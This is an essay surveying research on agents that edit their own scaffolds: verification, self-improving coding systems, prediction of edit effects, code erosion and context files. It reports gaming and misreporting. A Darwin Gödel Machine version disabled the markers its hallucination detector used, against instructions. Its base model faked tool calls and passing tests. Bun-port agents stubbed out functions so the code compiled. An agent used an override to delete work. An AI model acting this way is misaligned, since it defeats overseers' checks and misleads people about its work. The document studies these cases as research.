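A system can also write a specification for a single property and leave everything else unspecified. To enforce the rule about destructive commands, for example, the scaffold could send every command through this function:

```
def run(command):
    if not known_safe(command):
        if not user_approves(command):
            return "refused"
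    return execute(command)
```

The function can reach `execute` only if `known_safe` or `user_approves` returns true. The rule therefore holds if three conditions are met:

- `known_safe` returns true only for commands that destroy nothing. A short, fixed list of permitted commands is the easiest way to ensure this.
- `user_approves` returns true only if the user has approved that exact command.
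- No other code can run commands or delete files directly, or alter these functions.

The agent's developers could prove the last condition without analyzing the whole codebase. They could run the rest of the scaffold in a separate process from the approval code, and set the operating system to deny that process permission to start programs, delete files or change the approval code. The proof would then have to cover only the approval code and the operating system's controls. The agent could rewrite `condenser` in any way without needing a new proof, even if nobody understood the old version.

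In a project for the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers used seL4 in this way to run an ordinary, unverified Linux system in its own compartment on an unmanned helicopter. A team of attackers with access to that compartment could not break out of it.

### How much of the work language models can do

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker rejects any proof that contains a mistake, and the model can then try again. The system must still check that the model has not changed the statement it was supposed to prove or added a false assumption, since anything can be proved from assumptions that contradict each other.

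In the 2025 paper *VERINA*, Zhe Ye and colleagues gave models 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. With one attempt per task, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and a correct specification for 51.0%, but a valid proof for only 3.6%.

Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and asked models to write programs and prove that the programs met them. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus are designed for verifying programs and leave many proof steps to an automatic solver, which probably explains part of their lead over Lean. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

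VeruSAGE, a study from December 2025, is closer to the work on seL4. It tested combinations of model and agent on 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in the programming language Rust, and the best combination completed more than 80% of them. In 2026, AutoReal reported that its comparatively small model could prove about half of 660 theorems taken from seL4's proofs. More capable general models have appeared since these studies, so current success rates could be higher.

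These results suggest that writing seL4's 23 lines of proof per line of code, and repairing the proofs after each edit, would take far less human time today. But a success rate on separate theorems does not directly show how much time a whole project would save, because a few difficult theorems can take most of the time. In the studies of Rust systems and seL4, people had also written the specifications and divided the work into suitable theorems beforehand. An agent with a poorly documented scaffold would have to do both itself, and the best model tested in VERINA got about half of its specifications wrong on much smaller programs.

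A valid proof can also establish too little if the specification is weak. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported in early 2026 that an AI agent had translated the widely used compression library zlib into Lean with little human guidance and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. This guarantee is useful and requires no knowledge of why zlib's developers wrote the code as they did. But a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the same theorem without compressing anything.

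## Agents that edit agent code and test the result

An agent that cannot prove an edit safe can run the edited version and see how well it works. Most systems that modify themselves today do this in a loop:

1. An agent reads a scaffold's code and the logs of tasks it failed.
2. It proposes an edit and makes it in a copy of the scaffold.
3. The new version attempts a set of benchmark tasks.
4. The system keeps or discards the new version depending on the results, then starts again.

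With this loop, an agent could raise its limit on tool outputs and keep the edit if the new version solved more tasks, without knowing that `condenser` exists. But if all the benchmark conversations were short, the agent would not find out that the edit harms long ones.

### Three systems that edit their own code

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent that has access to its whole Python codebase. SICA started with tools for editing files and running commands, three sub-agents for parts of a task, and a monitor that checks for loops and other unproductive behaviour. In each round, the highest-scoring version so far reviews earlier versions' results, chooses an improvement and writes the next version.

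SICA's score combines the share of tasks solved, *p*, with the average cost and time per task:

U = 0.5*p* + 0.25(1 − cost/$10) + 0.25(1 − time/300 s)

An edit that helps the agent solve 10 percentage points more tasks adds 0.05 to U. If the edit also raises the cost from $2 to $4 per task, U drops by the same 0.05, so the edited agent scores no higher than the original.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark tests. The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. Any version in the archive can become the parent of a new one, even if it scores badly, but the system favours those with high scores and few offspring.

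The Darwin Gödel Machine turns test results into an instruction for the next edit, using a step that the researchers wrote and the agent cannot change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the tasks, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself.

| | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
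|---|---|---|---|
| Editable code | Whole Python codebase | The agent's own Python codebase | Task agent and meta agent |
| Next editor | Highest-scoring version so far | Any archived version, with a preference for high scores | Any archived version, with a preference for high scores |
| Starting code | Several tools, three sub-agents, a monitor | Two tools | Two tools and one model call per task |
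| Rounds | 15 | 80 | 80 for coding |
| Coding results | 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot | 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot |

None of the three systems changes the weights of its base model in these experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents also use fixed rules for testing versions and choosing parents, except in a preliminary experiment where hyperagents modified the rule for choosing parents.

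Many of the edits are ones a programmer might make. SICA could at first only overwrite whole files, but it soon wrote tools for changing selected lines. The Darwin Gödel Machine made a similar improvement. It also began to attempt each task several times and have a model choose the best solution.

The scores rise unevenly. SICA's result on SWE-bench Verified fell from 44% to 27% in round 13, then rose to 53% in round 14. Some of this variation may be luck. With 50 tasks, an agent that solves half on average will score below 43% or above 57% about a third of the time.

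The starting programs were also much easier to understand than an old, undocumented codebase. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents both started from deliberately simple programs, and a language model could probably read all of the code that mattered. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the loop would perform on a tangled scaffold of 200,000 lines.

### Whether the editor gets better at editing

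The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark tasks involve editing code, so an agent that improves at them should also improve at editing its own code. When Zhang and colleagues used the original agent as the editor throughout, the gains tapered off early.

The Hyperagents experiments test this more directly. Zhang and colleagues developed hyperagents on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. They then froze the meta agents and gave each 50 attempts to build a task agent for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

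The starting task agents scored at or near 0%. With the original meta agent, the best result after 50 attempts was still typically 0%, while the developed hyperagents reached 63%. Transferring only the developed meta agent gave 62%, and transferring only the developed task agent gave 10%. Development had therefore improved the meta agents in ways that carried over to a new task.

The size of the gap is misleading, though, because the original task agent scored zero for failing to give its answers in the required format, and an editor could gain a lot by fixing that alone. When the hyperagents could also keep editing their meta agents for 200 rounds, the transferred ones reached 64% and new ones 61%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

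The developed meta agents had also added a performance tracker and a written memory to themselves. In one memory entry, version 55 of the paper reviewer was right 63% of the time but accepted only 25% of papers, while version 64 was right 61% of the time and accepted 53%. The entry includes a proposal to combine the strengths of both. According to a later entry, the reviewer was accepting 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time because version 65 had overcorrected.

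Such notes are a simple self-model because they connect edits with changes in behaviour. In this case, the meta agent had a plausible explanation for the failure only after the test revealed it.

### A perfect score for removing the detector

In another experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to correct a fault in its base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long conversations, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its results instead of using the tool. For example, it might write that all the tests had passed without having run any.

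To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. Markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a tool call. Versions could score up to 2.0 for avoiding such imitations and using real tools. One version scored 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another scored 2.0 after only two edits because it had stopped writing the markers, even though its instructions forbade changing them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer find them.

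The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agent, and they found that gaming was more common when the agent could see it. A comment in the edit describes it as a change to a structured log format, so the agent may not have been trying to deceive anyone. An edit that disables a detector by accident scores as high as one that does so on purpose, so selection will keep either.

### Predicting which tasks an edit will fix or break

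A rising score does not show whether an agent knew what its edits would do. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Harness Engineering* by requiring the agent to predict the effect of each edit. One agent edited another's scaffold, and both used GPT-5.4 with the same settings. The editor was not modifying itself, but it was predicting the behaviour of a system built on the same base model.

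The second agent attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, which involve working at a computer's command line. A third agent summarised the logs. For each edit, the editor recorded the evidence of a problem, its suspected cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. The next round of tests showed which predictions were correct, and the system could undo edits that had not worked. The editor was not allowed to change the tests, the base model or the amount of reasoning the model could do.

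After ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the best version solved 77.0% of the tasks, up from 69.7%, a gain of six or seven tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which the editor had not used, the new scaffold solved 75.6% of the 500 tasks, two more than the original, which solved 75.2%. It also used 12% fewer tokens.

One set of edits shows how the editor learned from failures. On one task, the agent had to produce an image. It made a correct one, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up. The editor added a guard to the command tool that blocked the deletion of checked results, and the agent passed. But the guard had an override, and on another task the agent set up a working website, then used the override to delete the page it had just published. The editor removed the override three rounds after adding the guard.

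The table gives the average accuracy of the editor's predictions over nine rounds. The random figures are for picking the same number of tasks by chance.

| Prediction | Precision | Random precision | Recall | Random recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits will fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits will break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

In total, the editor predicted 43 task regressions, but only five occurred. It missed another 40, so it foresaw five of the 45 regressions that occurred.

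We can estimate the numbers of actual and predicted fixes from the precision and recall of random guessing. Nine rounds of 89 tasks give 801 chances for a fix. Random guesses are right as often as fixes occur, so 6.5% precision implies about 52 fixes. Random recall equals the share of tasks predicted to be fixed, so 10.6% implies about 85 predictions. Between 27 and 29 of these were correct, so the editor predicted roughly half of the fixes, but about two-thirds of the fixes it predicted did not happen.

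### How much the prediction figures show

Lin and colleagues conclude that the editor is good at targeting fixes but blind to regressions. The comparison with random guessing exaggerates this difference, because only failing tasks can be fixed and only passing tasks can regress.

If 25 of the 89 tasks were failing in a typical round, guessing at random from those tasks would predict fixes correctly about 23% of the time, since there were about six fixes a round. There were five regressions a round, so guessing at random from the 64 passing tasks would predict them correctly about 8% of the time. On these rough assumptions, the editor's predictions of both fixes and regressions were about one and a half times as precise as these guesses.

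Even the small advantage on regressions is uncertain. A random pick of 43 tasks would include two or three regressions on average, and at least five about one time in ten.

Some regressions may have been impossible to predict. The base model's behavior varies between runs, and the examples in the paper show two attempts at each task per round. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task on each attempt, its score on that task will fall from one round to the next 31% of the time, even if nobody edits the scaffold. A perfect causal model would not make these regressions predictable, although it could show which tasks were unreliable.

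Edits also affected one another. Lin and colleagues tested each new component separately on the original scaffold. The memory raised the score by 5.6 percentage points, the tools by 3.3, and the middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) by 2.2, while the system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete scaffold gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to components that make the agent repeat similar checks, which uses up its time on long tasks. An editor that knew each component's separate effect would still have needed to predict how the components interact.

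So the editor had some useful knowledge of what its edits would achieve, but it could not reliably predict what they would break. If it had relied on its predictions instead of testing, it would have missed 40 of the 45 regressions.

### A forecaster that the agent can edit

Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, use predictions to improve an edit before testing it. They add a forecaster to Hyperagents. The forecaster is a small program that calls a language model with fixed weights, and the meta agent can edit its code and instructions. For coding tasks, it works as follows:

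1. The meta agent drafts an edit.
2. The forecaster reads the draft, the current agent's results and the records of past edits. For each task, it estimates the probabilities that the new version will solve it, submit a patch that fails, run out of time or steps, or finish without a patch.
3. The system adds up the chances of success and corrects for the forecaster's usual optimism or pessimism.
4. If the corrected forecast is below the current agent's score, the meta agent sees the forecast and may revise the draft once.
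5. The new version attempts the tasks, whatever the final forecast is.

Suppose the current agent solves four of ten tasks. The forecaster predicts that the new version will solve 4.5, but its past forecasts were one task too high on average. The corrected forecast is 3.5, which is below the current agent's score, so the meta agent reviews the draft again.

In one case, an edit to a prompt had left some text outside its quotation marks, which would have stopped the program from running. The forecaster gave every task an 88% chance of being incomplete. The meta agent had noticed the damage earlier but had reached its limit on tool calls before finishing the repair. After the forecast, it checked the file and repaired it, and the new version solved 11 tasks.

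Every five rounds, the meta agent also uses past forecasts and outcomes to write a new version of the forecaster. Both versions then forecast the results of the next five edits. The new version replaces the old one only if its forecasts for individual tasks are more accurate and its forecasts of overall scores are no worse, apart from any constant bias.

The Brier loss measures forecast accuracy on coding tasks. For each outcome, it takes the difference between the forecast probability and 1 if the outcome occurred or 0 if it did not, then adds up the squares of these differences. If the forecaster gives four outcomes 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%, and the second occurs, the loss is 0.6² + 0.7² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.86. Giving each outcome 25% would always produce a loss of 0.75.

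### Where the forecaster's advantage comes from

Xie and colleagues ran each method five times, for 40 rounds a run, and tested the best agent from each run on 166 new coding tasks. The starting agent solved 27 of them. The median result was 49 solved tasks with forecasts, a gain of 13.25 percentage points, and 36 without, a gain of 5.42 points.

However, the runs with forecasts used about 170 million tokens on average, compared with 49 million for ordinary Hyperagents. Xie and colleagues therefore also compared how high the best score was, on average, over the same number of tokens, and forecasting still had an advantage of 10.9%.

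Some of the benefit may come from giving the meta agent a second chance, whether or not it sees a forecast. The table shows how new versions did on a quick ten-task test. A version had to solve at least four tasks to go on to the full test.

| Method | Average tasks solved | Versions reaching the full test |
|---|---|---|
| No second look | 17.00% | 5.0% |
| Second look at every draft, no forecast | 29.25% | 35.0% |
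| Second look at every draft, with forecast | 36.50% | 57.5% |
| Second look only after a poor forecast | 29.50% | 45.0% |

A second look without a forecast accounts for much of the improvement. Forecasts appear to add more, but the evidence for this is weak. Each method had five runs, and the confidence intervals for the advantage of selective forecasting over a second look alone include zero, both for runs of equal length and for equal numbers of tokens.

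The forecasts improved with experience. On a fixed set of early edits, the final forecasters had 8.7% to 24.4% lower loss than the original ones. They may have learned from some of those edits, so later edits are a better test. New versions of the forecaster did better on later edits in 19 of 28 comparisons, and about 14 would be expected by chance.

Forecasts can improve without a better understanding of the code. One updated forecaster began to calculate how often past agents had solved each task and used these rates as its starting point, a sensible method that would work even if the forecaster knew nothing about the edit. Its loss on the next five edits fell from 0.617 to 0.595, still not far below the 0.75 it would get by giving every outcome the same probability.

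Xie and colleagues tested how much seeing the code helped the forecaster by having it make two predictions for each of 15 edits in the paper-review and robotics experiments, one with the edit and one without it. Seeing the edit reduced the loss by 16.25%, so the forecaster was learning something from the code as well as from past results, as the models trained on mutations and service failures did. The researchers have not reported the forecaster's precision and recall for regressions, so it is unclear whether it would have given more warnings than the editor in Agentic Harness Engineering.

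### Whether selection makes understanding unnecessary

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved without having to predict the effects of their edits. If trials used no resources and the tests measured everything that mattered, a system could keep trying edits until one worked, and it would not need a self-model.

Trials take a lot of money and time. SICA's 15 rounds cost about $7,000, and one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks. In the coding experiments with Hyperagents, typically only two of 40 edits were good enough for the full test if the meta agent did not review them. The number rose to 14 with a review and to 23 with forecasts for every draft. Even a poor self-model can be worthwhile if it prevents enough wasted trials.

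The second look without a forecast is a limited form of self-improvement without evaluation, because the meta agent revised its draft without new test results. It evidently had knowledge it had not used the first time. But a system that never tested its edits would have no reliable way to find errors it did not already suspect, so a problem like the paper reviewer's 94% acceptance rate could have persisted.

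Tests miss failures too. If an edit makes one task in 1,000 fail, a test of 200 tasks has an 18% chance of revealing it. An agent that knew how the output limit affects `condenser` could add long conversations to its tests.

Choosing the best of many noisy results also makes progress look greater than it is. If 80 equally good agents each attempted 60 tasks, with a 50% chance of solving each one, the highest score would probably be about 65%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this problem by testing its most promising agents on 200 tasks.

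An agent's current score may also be a poor guide to later improvement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents, so a rule that discarded every agent that did worse than its parent would have ended that line. Wenyi Wang and colleagues, who developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025, found that an agent's benchmark score often doesn't predict how well its descendants will do. Their system therefore scores an agent by its descendants' results, and it outperformed SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine with less computing time.

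Judging agents by their descendants still requires trials over more than one generation. A causal model could in principle identify a useful but temporarily harmful edit sooner. For example, it might predict that a new log format will break an old tool but make later faults much easier to find. None of these experiments tests predictions that far ahead, though Xie and colleagues suggest extending their forecaster to sequences of edits.

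### Whether fixed weights impose a ceiling

The usual argument for a ceiling is that a scaffold can only make better use of the abilities its base model already has. The same model writes the edits, so it will eventually run out of improvements it can find. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues say their system is limited by its underlying model and propose letting future versions rewrite their own training code.

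Some results fit this argument. When Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA on hard mathematics and science questions, it improved very little. Its scaffold averaged 76%, while o3-mini, one of the models it used, by itself scored 87% and 79% on the two sets of questions. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

Changing the model can matter more than improving the scaffold. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SICA reached 53% and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50% on parts of SWE-bench Verified. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 solved 75.2% of the full benchmark with a scaffold that had only a command tool.

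A scaffold can leave much of a model's ability unused. The Darwin Gödel Machine developed its best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the best agent 59.5%. A model's benchmark score with a simple scaffold therefore does not show the highest score it could reach.

The argument for a low ceiling also assumes, among other things, that the base model does all the difficult work, but a scaffold can contain ordinary programs that do things the model does badly, such as exact arithmetic or a search through millions of possibilities. Python can express any computable procedure, so the limit is which programs the editor can find and recognise as useful.

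A system can solve a task that its model usually fails if it can make repeated attempts and test the results. If the model solves the task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, and a reliable test identifies correct answers, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.1 and 20 attempts, this is 88%. If *p* is zero, more attempts won't help, although the scaffold might divide the task into steps that the model can do. Without a reliable test, the system needs some other way to recognise the correct answer.

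The argument also assumes that the system gets no useful information from outside. Test results, documentation and records of past mistakes can supply knowledge that is not in the weights. In Agentic Harness Engineering, adding a memory with 12 lessons to the original scaffold raised its score on the hardest tasks from 51.7% to 63.3%.

The fixed-weights argument therefore supports a limit on what a particular model is likely to achieve with a given budget, tools and information, but it does not establish how high that limit is. The same applies to a self-model. Xie and colleagues' forecaster became more accurate without changing its weights, because the meta agent improved the forecaster's code and instructions and the forecaster's record of past edits grew.

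## What happens to the codebase over many modifications

Even if an agent correctly predicts the effect of an edit, the edit changes the code that the agent's self-model describes. Suppose the agent keeps 1,000 notes about its scaffold, such as "`condenser` runs about once every 200 steps", and each edit makes a random 1% of them false. If it never updates the notes, about 37% will still be true after 100 edits. Raising the limit on tool outputs would make the note about `condenser` false without changing the code of `condenser`, so the agent can't find every stale note by checking which files have changed.

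Hidden breakages accumulate too. If each edit has a 5% chance of breaking something that the tests miss, 50 edits have a 92% chance of causing at least one such breakage. Later edits may then rely on the broken behaviour, which makes it harder to fix.

An agent could reread its whole scaffold after each edit to keep its model of the code up to date. Rereading would not help if the edits also made the code harder to understand.

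### Lehman's laws

In the 1970s, Meir Lehman and László Belady studied how IBM's operating system OS/360 changed from release to release. Lehman turned their findings into a set of laws about programs that people use for real-world activities. According to the law of continuing change, such a program becomes less and less useful unless people keep adapting it. According to the law of increasing complexity, these changes make the program more complex unless somebody works to prevent it. An agent's scaffold is this kind of program, because its users, base models and outside services keep changing.

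Fred Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360, reported Lehman and Belady's finding that the number of modules grew linearly with each release, but the number of modules that each release affected grew exponentially. In a codebase like that, an agent would have to trace the effects of its edits through more and more modules.

Other software has aged better. Ayelet Israeli and Dror Feitelson (2010) examined about 800 versions of the Linux kernel and found that its total complexity had grown while the average complexity of its functions had fallen, partly because developers had added many small functions. This finding is consistent with the law, which makes an exception for systems whose developers work to control complexity, as the Linux developers may have done. That exception makes the law hard to test unless researchers measure the work separately. Average complexity also leaves out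 couplings between functions, which cause many of the regressions that are hardest to predict.

### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints require the tool to support other programming languages, search by code structure, and fix code automatically. An agent that built Python-specific rules into its first version may have to rewrite much of it.

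At each checkpoint, the agent sees its existing code and the new requirements, but not the tests or its earlier conversation. Without that conversation, it has to work out its own design from the code, like an agent that starts a new session on its own scaffold.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, but it passed all the tests at only 14.8% of the checkpoints. It passed all the tests for the new requirements at 28.1% of them, so in nearly half of these cases the program failed to meet some earlier requirement. No model completed a whole problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then.

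Orlanski and colleagues also measured how much of the complexity was concentrated in a few functions, which they call erosion. They score each function by multiplying its cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of branches plus one, by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total score that comes from functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10.

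For example, a function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines counts for 20 × √100 = 200. Ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each count for 4 × √25 = 20, so together they count for 200. A program made of these 11 functions has an erosion of 200/400 = 0.5. If the agent adds five branches and 21 lines to the large function, it counts for 25 × √121 = 275, and erosion rises to 275/475 ≈ 0.58.

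The table compares the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code.

| | Agents' programs | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The model handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches instead of one shared function. On average, the last checkpoint of a problem cost 2.2 times as much as the first.

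The comparison with human projects is rough, because the agents wrote small programs from scratch, while many of the human projects were large and had existed for years. The human figures also support Lehman's law only weakly, since erosion rose in barely more than half of the projects.

### Whether cleaner code helped the agents

Reducing erosion did not improve agents' results, though it should have if erosion made programs harder for them to extend. When Orlanski and colleagues gave three models a list of common faults to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Averaged over the three models, that share fell by 2.4 percentage points. The programs started out cleaner but mostly still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

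The extra instructions may have distracted the models from the requirements. The problems also had only three to eight checkpoints, which may be too few for the benefits of a clean design to appear. But the results don't show that lower erosion makes code easier for an agent to modify, and the experiment did not test whether agents could predict the effects of their changes.

### Breakages in longer projects

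*SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark that Gangda Deng and colleagues first released as EvoClaw, has agents develop existing projects through a series of milestones, each starting from the code the agent left at the previous one. The score depends on how much of the new functionality works and on what share of the changed test results are improvements. If an agent's edits make nine failing tests pass and three passing tests fail, that share is 9/12, or 75%. To get a good score, an agent has to add new features without breaking old ones.

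*Agentic Software* (2026) reports that success rates on EvoClaw fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% in continuous development. The paper attributes the drop partly to small early errors that cause further failures, and partly to agents losing track of dependencies as the code grows. Both explanations are plausible, but the drop does not show how much each contributed.

An average score can hide this damage. An edit that fixes 12 tasks and breaks eight has the same net gain as one that fixes four and breaks none, but later edits then start from code with eight new faults. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend reporting gains and regressions separately and testing agents over long periods. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists improving a scaffold without regressions as an open problem.

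### Whether context files help

A system could try to preserve its understanding by documenting itself. Many software projects now include a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent loads at the start of each session. It typically contains an overview of the code, instructions for running tests, and the project's conventions. An agent that wrote such a file about its own scaffold would have a simple self-model that lasted between sessions.

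*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents with and without context files. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new tasks from less popular projects whose developers had written their own context files. The table shows the average changes compared with having no file.

| Author of the file | Tasks | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | SWE-bench | −0.5 points | +20% |
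| Language model | New tasks | −2 points | +23% |
| Developers | New tasks | +2.4 points | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success rate was statistically significant. The agents did follow the files' instructions. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the code did not help them find the relevant files sooner.

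The projects already had other documentation, which may have made the files redundant. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the other documentation, the files written by language models raised the success rate by an average of 2.7 points. This result is the closest to the case of a poorly documented codebase. However, the models wrote the files before the documentation was removed and could have copied useful information from it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model can document code that never had any documentation.

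Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no clear effect on success. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. In the narrowly failed runs Khatri examined, the agents had rarely lacked a fact about the project. In one, the agent built an entire optimisation step but made a mistake in it. In another, the agent renewed a login token only after a request had failed, although the task required renewing it in advance.

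Khatri's study had only 17 tasks, and he estimated that it had a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. It does include an example of how a specific fact can help. One project's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and took about a quarter less time.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports more general savings, with average output and completion time both falling by about 20%. Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs, but they used different projects and counted the price of everything the model read as well as what it wrote.

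All three studies used separate tasks, so they don't show whether documentation becomes more valuable over a long series of edits. Zhou and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests agents on a sequence of tasks. Agents that built a lasting collection of skills did about as well as agents that only kept earlier work in their context, and the weaker agents ended up with fragmented collections that suited only particular tasks.

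The agent could still preserve the reasons that Naur thought a program's text leaves out by documenting them as it makes each edit.

### OpenAI's codebase written by Codex

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the most extensive published attempt to have agents maintain their own documentation. Starting with an empty repository in August 2025, a team at OpenAI built an internal product without writing any code by hand. After five months, Codex had written about a million lines, including tests and documentation, and the team had merged about 1,500 sets of changes. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven.

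The team began with one large AGENTS.md file. It took up space the agent needed for the task and quickly filled with outdated rules that the agent could not tell from current ones. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a directory of design documents, plans and records of decisions. Automatic checks look for missing links and outdated pages. Another agent regularly compares the documentation with the code's behaviour and proposes corrections.

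The team also restricted the structure of the code. Each area of the product has a fixed order of layers, and automatic checks reject any code that depends on a layer in the wrong direction. These rules make the effects of a change easier to predict because an agent can rule out many possible effects without reading the code. When a written rule isn't enough, the team turns it into a check. An agent could also turn its notes about the code's behaviour into tests. For example, a test that fails when `condenser` runs more than once in 100 steps would show that the note about it was out of date.

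These measures alone did not keep the code clean. Codex copied bad patterns it found in the repository, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down their preferences as rules and had agents search for violations in the background and propose repairs. Agents now do much of the work that, under Lehman's law, is needed to keep complexity down.

Lopopolo works at OpenAI and does not report defect rates or compare the project with one that lacked these measures. The team designed the product for agents from the start, so it never had to recover the structure of an old, tangled system. Lopopolo says the team does not know how coherent the architecture will remain over the years. Engineers still set priorities and judged the results, although they did not have to review every change. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, argues that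 such measures "can only go so far" in replacing developers' experience, and that they should direct human attention to where it matters most.

### Translating Bun in 11 days

Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler prevents many memory errors. He was the only engineer supervising the work, and up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The translation took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

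Bun's existing tests were essential, and the software developer Willison (2026) calls the test suite "a crucial enabling factor". The team had written the tests in TypeScript, and they check Bun's behaviour from outside, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The agents used the failures as a to-do list. Within two days of the first run on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked that they were running before he merged the new version.

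The agents also had the old code as a specification, so they did not need to know the reasons behind it. Some of the work still required causal knowledge. For every field in Bun's data structures, agents traced how the program used it to determine how long its memory had to remain available. Other agents then checked these conclusions for mistakes. The agents also had help from someone who knew the program well, since Sumner had spent about three hours discussing the translation rules with Claude.

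Even this large test suite missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's `assert` in Zig always evaluates the expression inside it, but Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of the version users receive, along with everything inside it. One such expression also registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading worked in the developers' test builds but sometimes failed for users.

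Another regression came from a placeholder that nobody replaced. An agent had set the size of a block of memory to 64, a value labeled as temporary in a code comment. This reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Many of the memory leaks disappeared because Rust automatically frees memory a program no longer needs, so these fixes are partly evidence of Rust's advantages rather than Claude's understanding.

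### Whether the port was self-modification

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun. According to Sumner, every version since 2.1.181, released on 17 June 2026, uses the Rust port. Willison checked his copy in July and found the version number Bun v1.4.0, although the latest official release of Bun was still v1.3.14. He also found the names of 563 Rust source files in the program.

Claude had therefore rewritten software that underlies the scaffold through which many people use Claude. This is self-modification in a practical sense, but a person chose the goal, designed the process and decided when to accept the result. The rewrite was also a single large change, so it does not show how well Claude could maintain the new code through hundreds of further changes.

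The port added more than one million lines, too many for Sumner to read them all closely. He compared many of them with the Zig code himself, but he relied heavily on agents to review each change, and checked that they were finding real errors. When he asked the agents to make all the code compile, they began replacing difficult functions with empty ones. He noticed this and changed the reviewing agents' instructions to stop it.

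### Claude's share of Anthropic's code and research

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. This figure doesn't show how well Claude understood the code, because a developer could decide exactly what each change should do, have Claude write it, and reject the versions that would cause problems. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports that Anthropic's developers have to check Claude's code line by line because it too often doesn't work.

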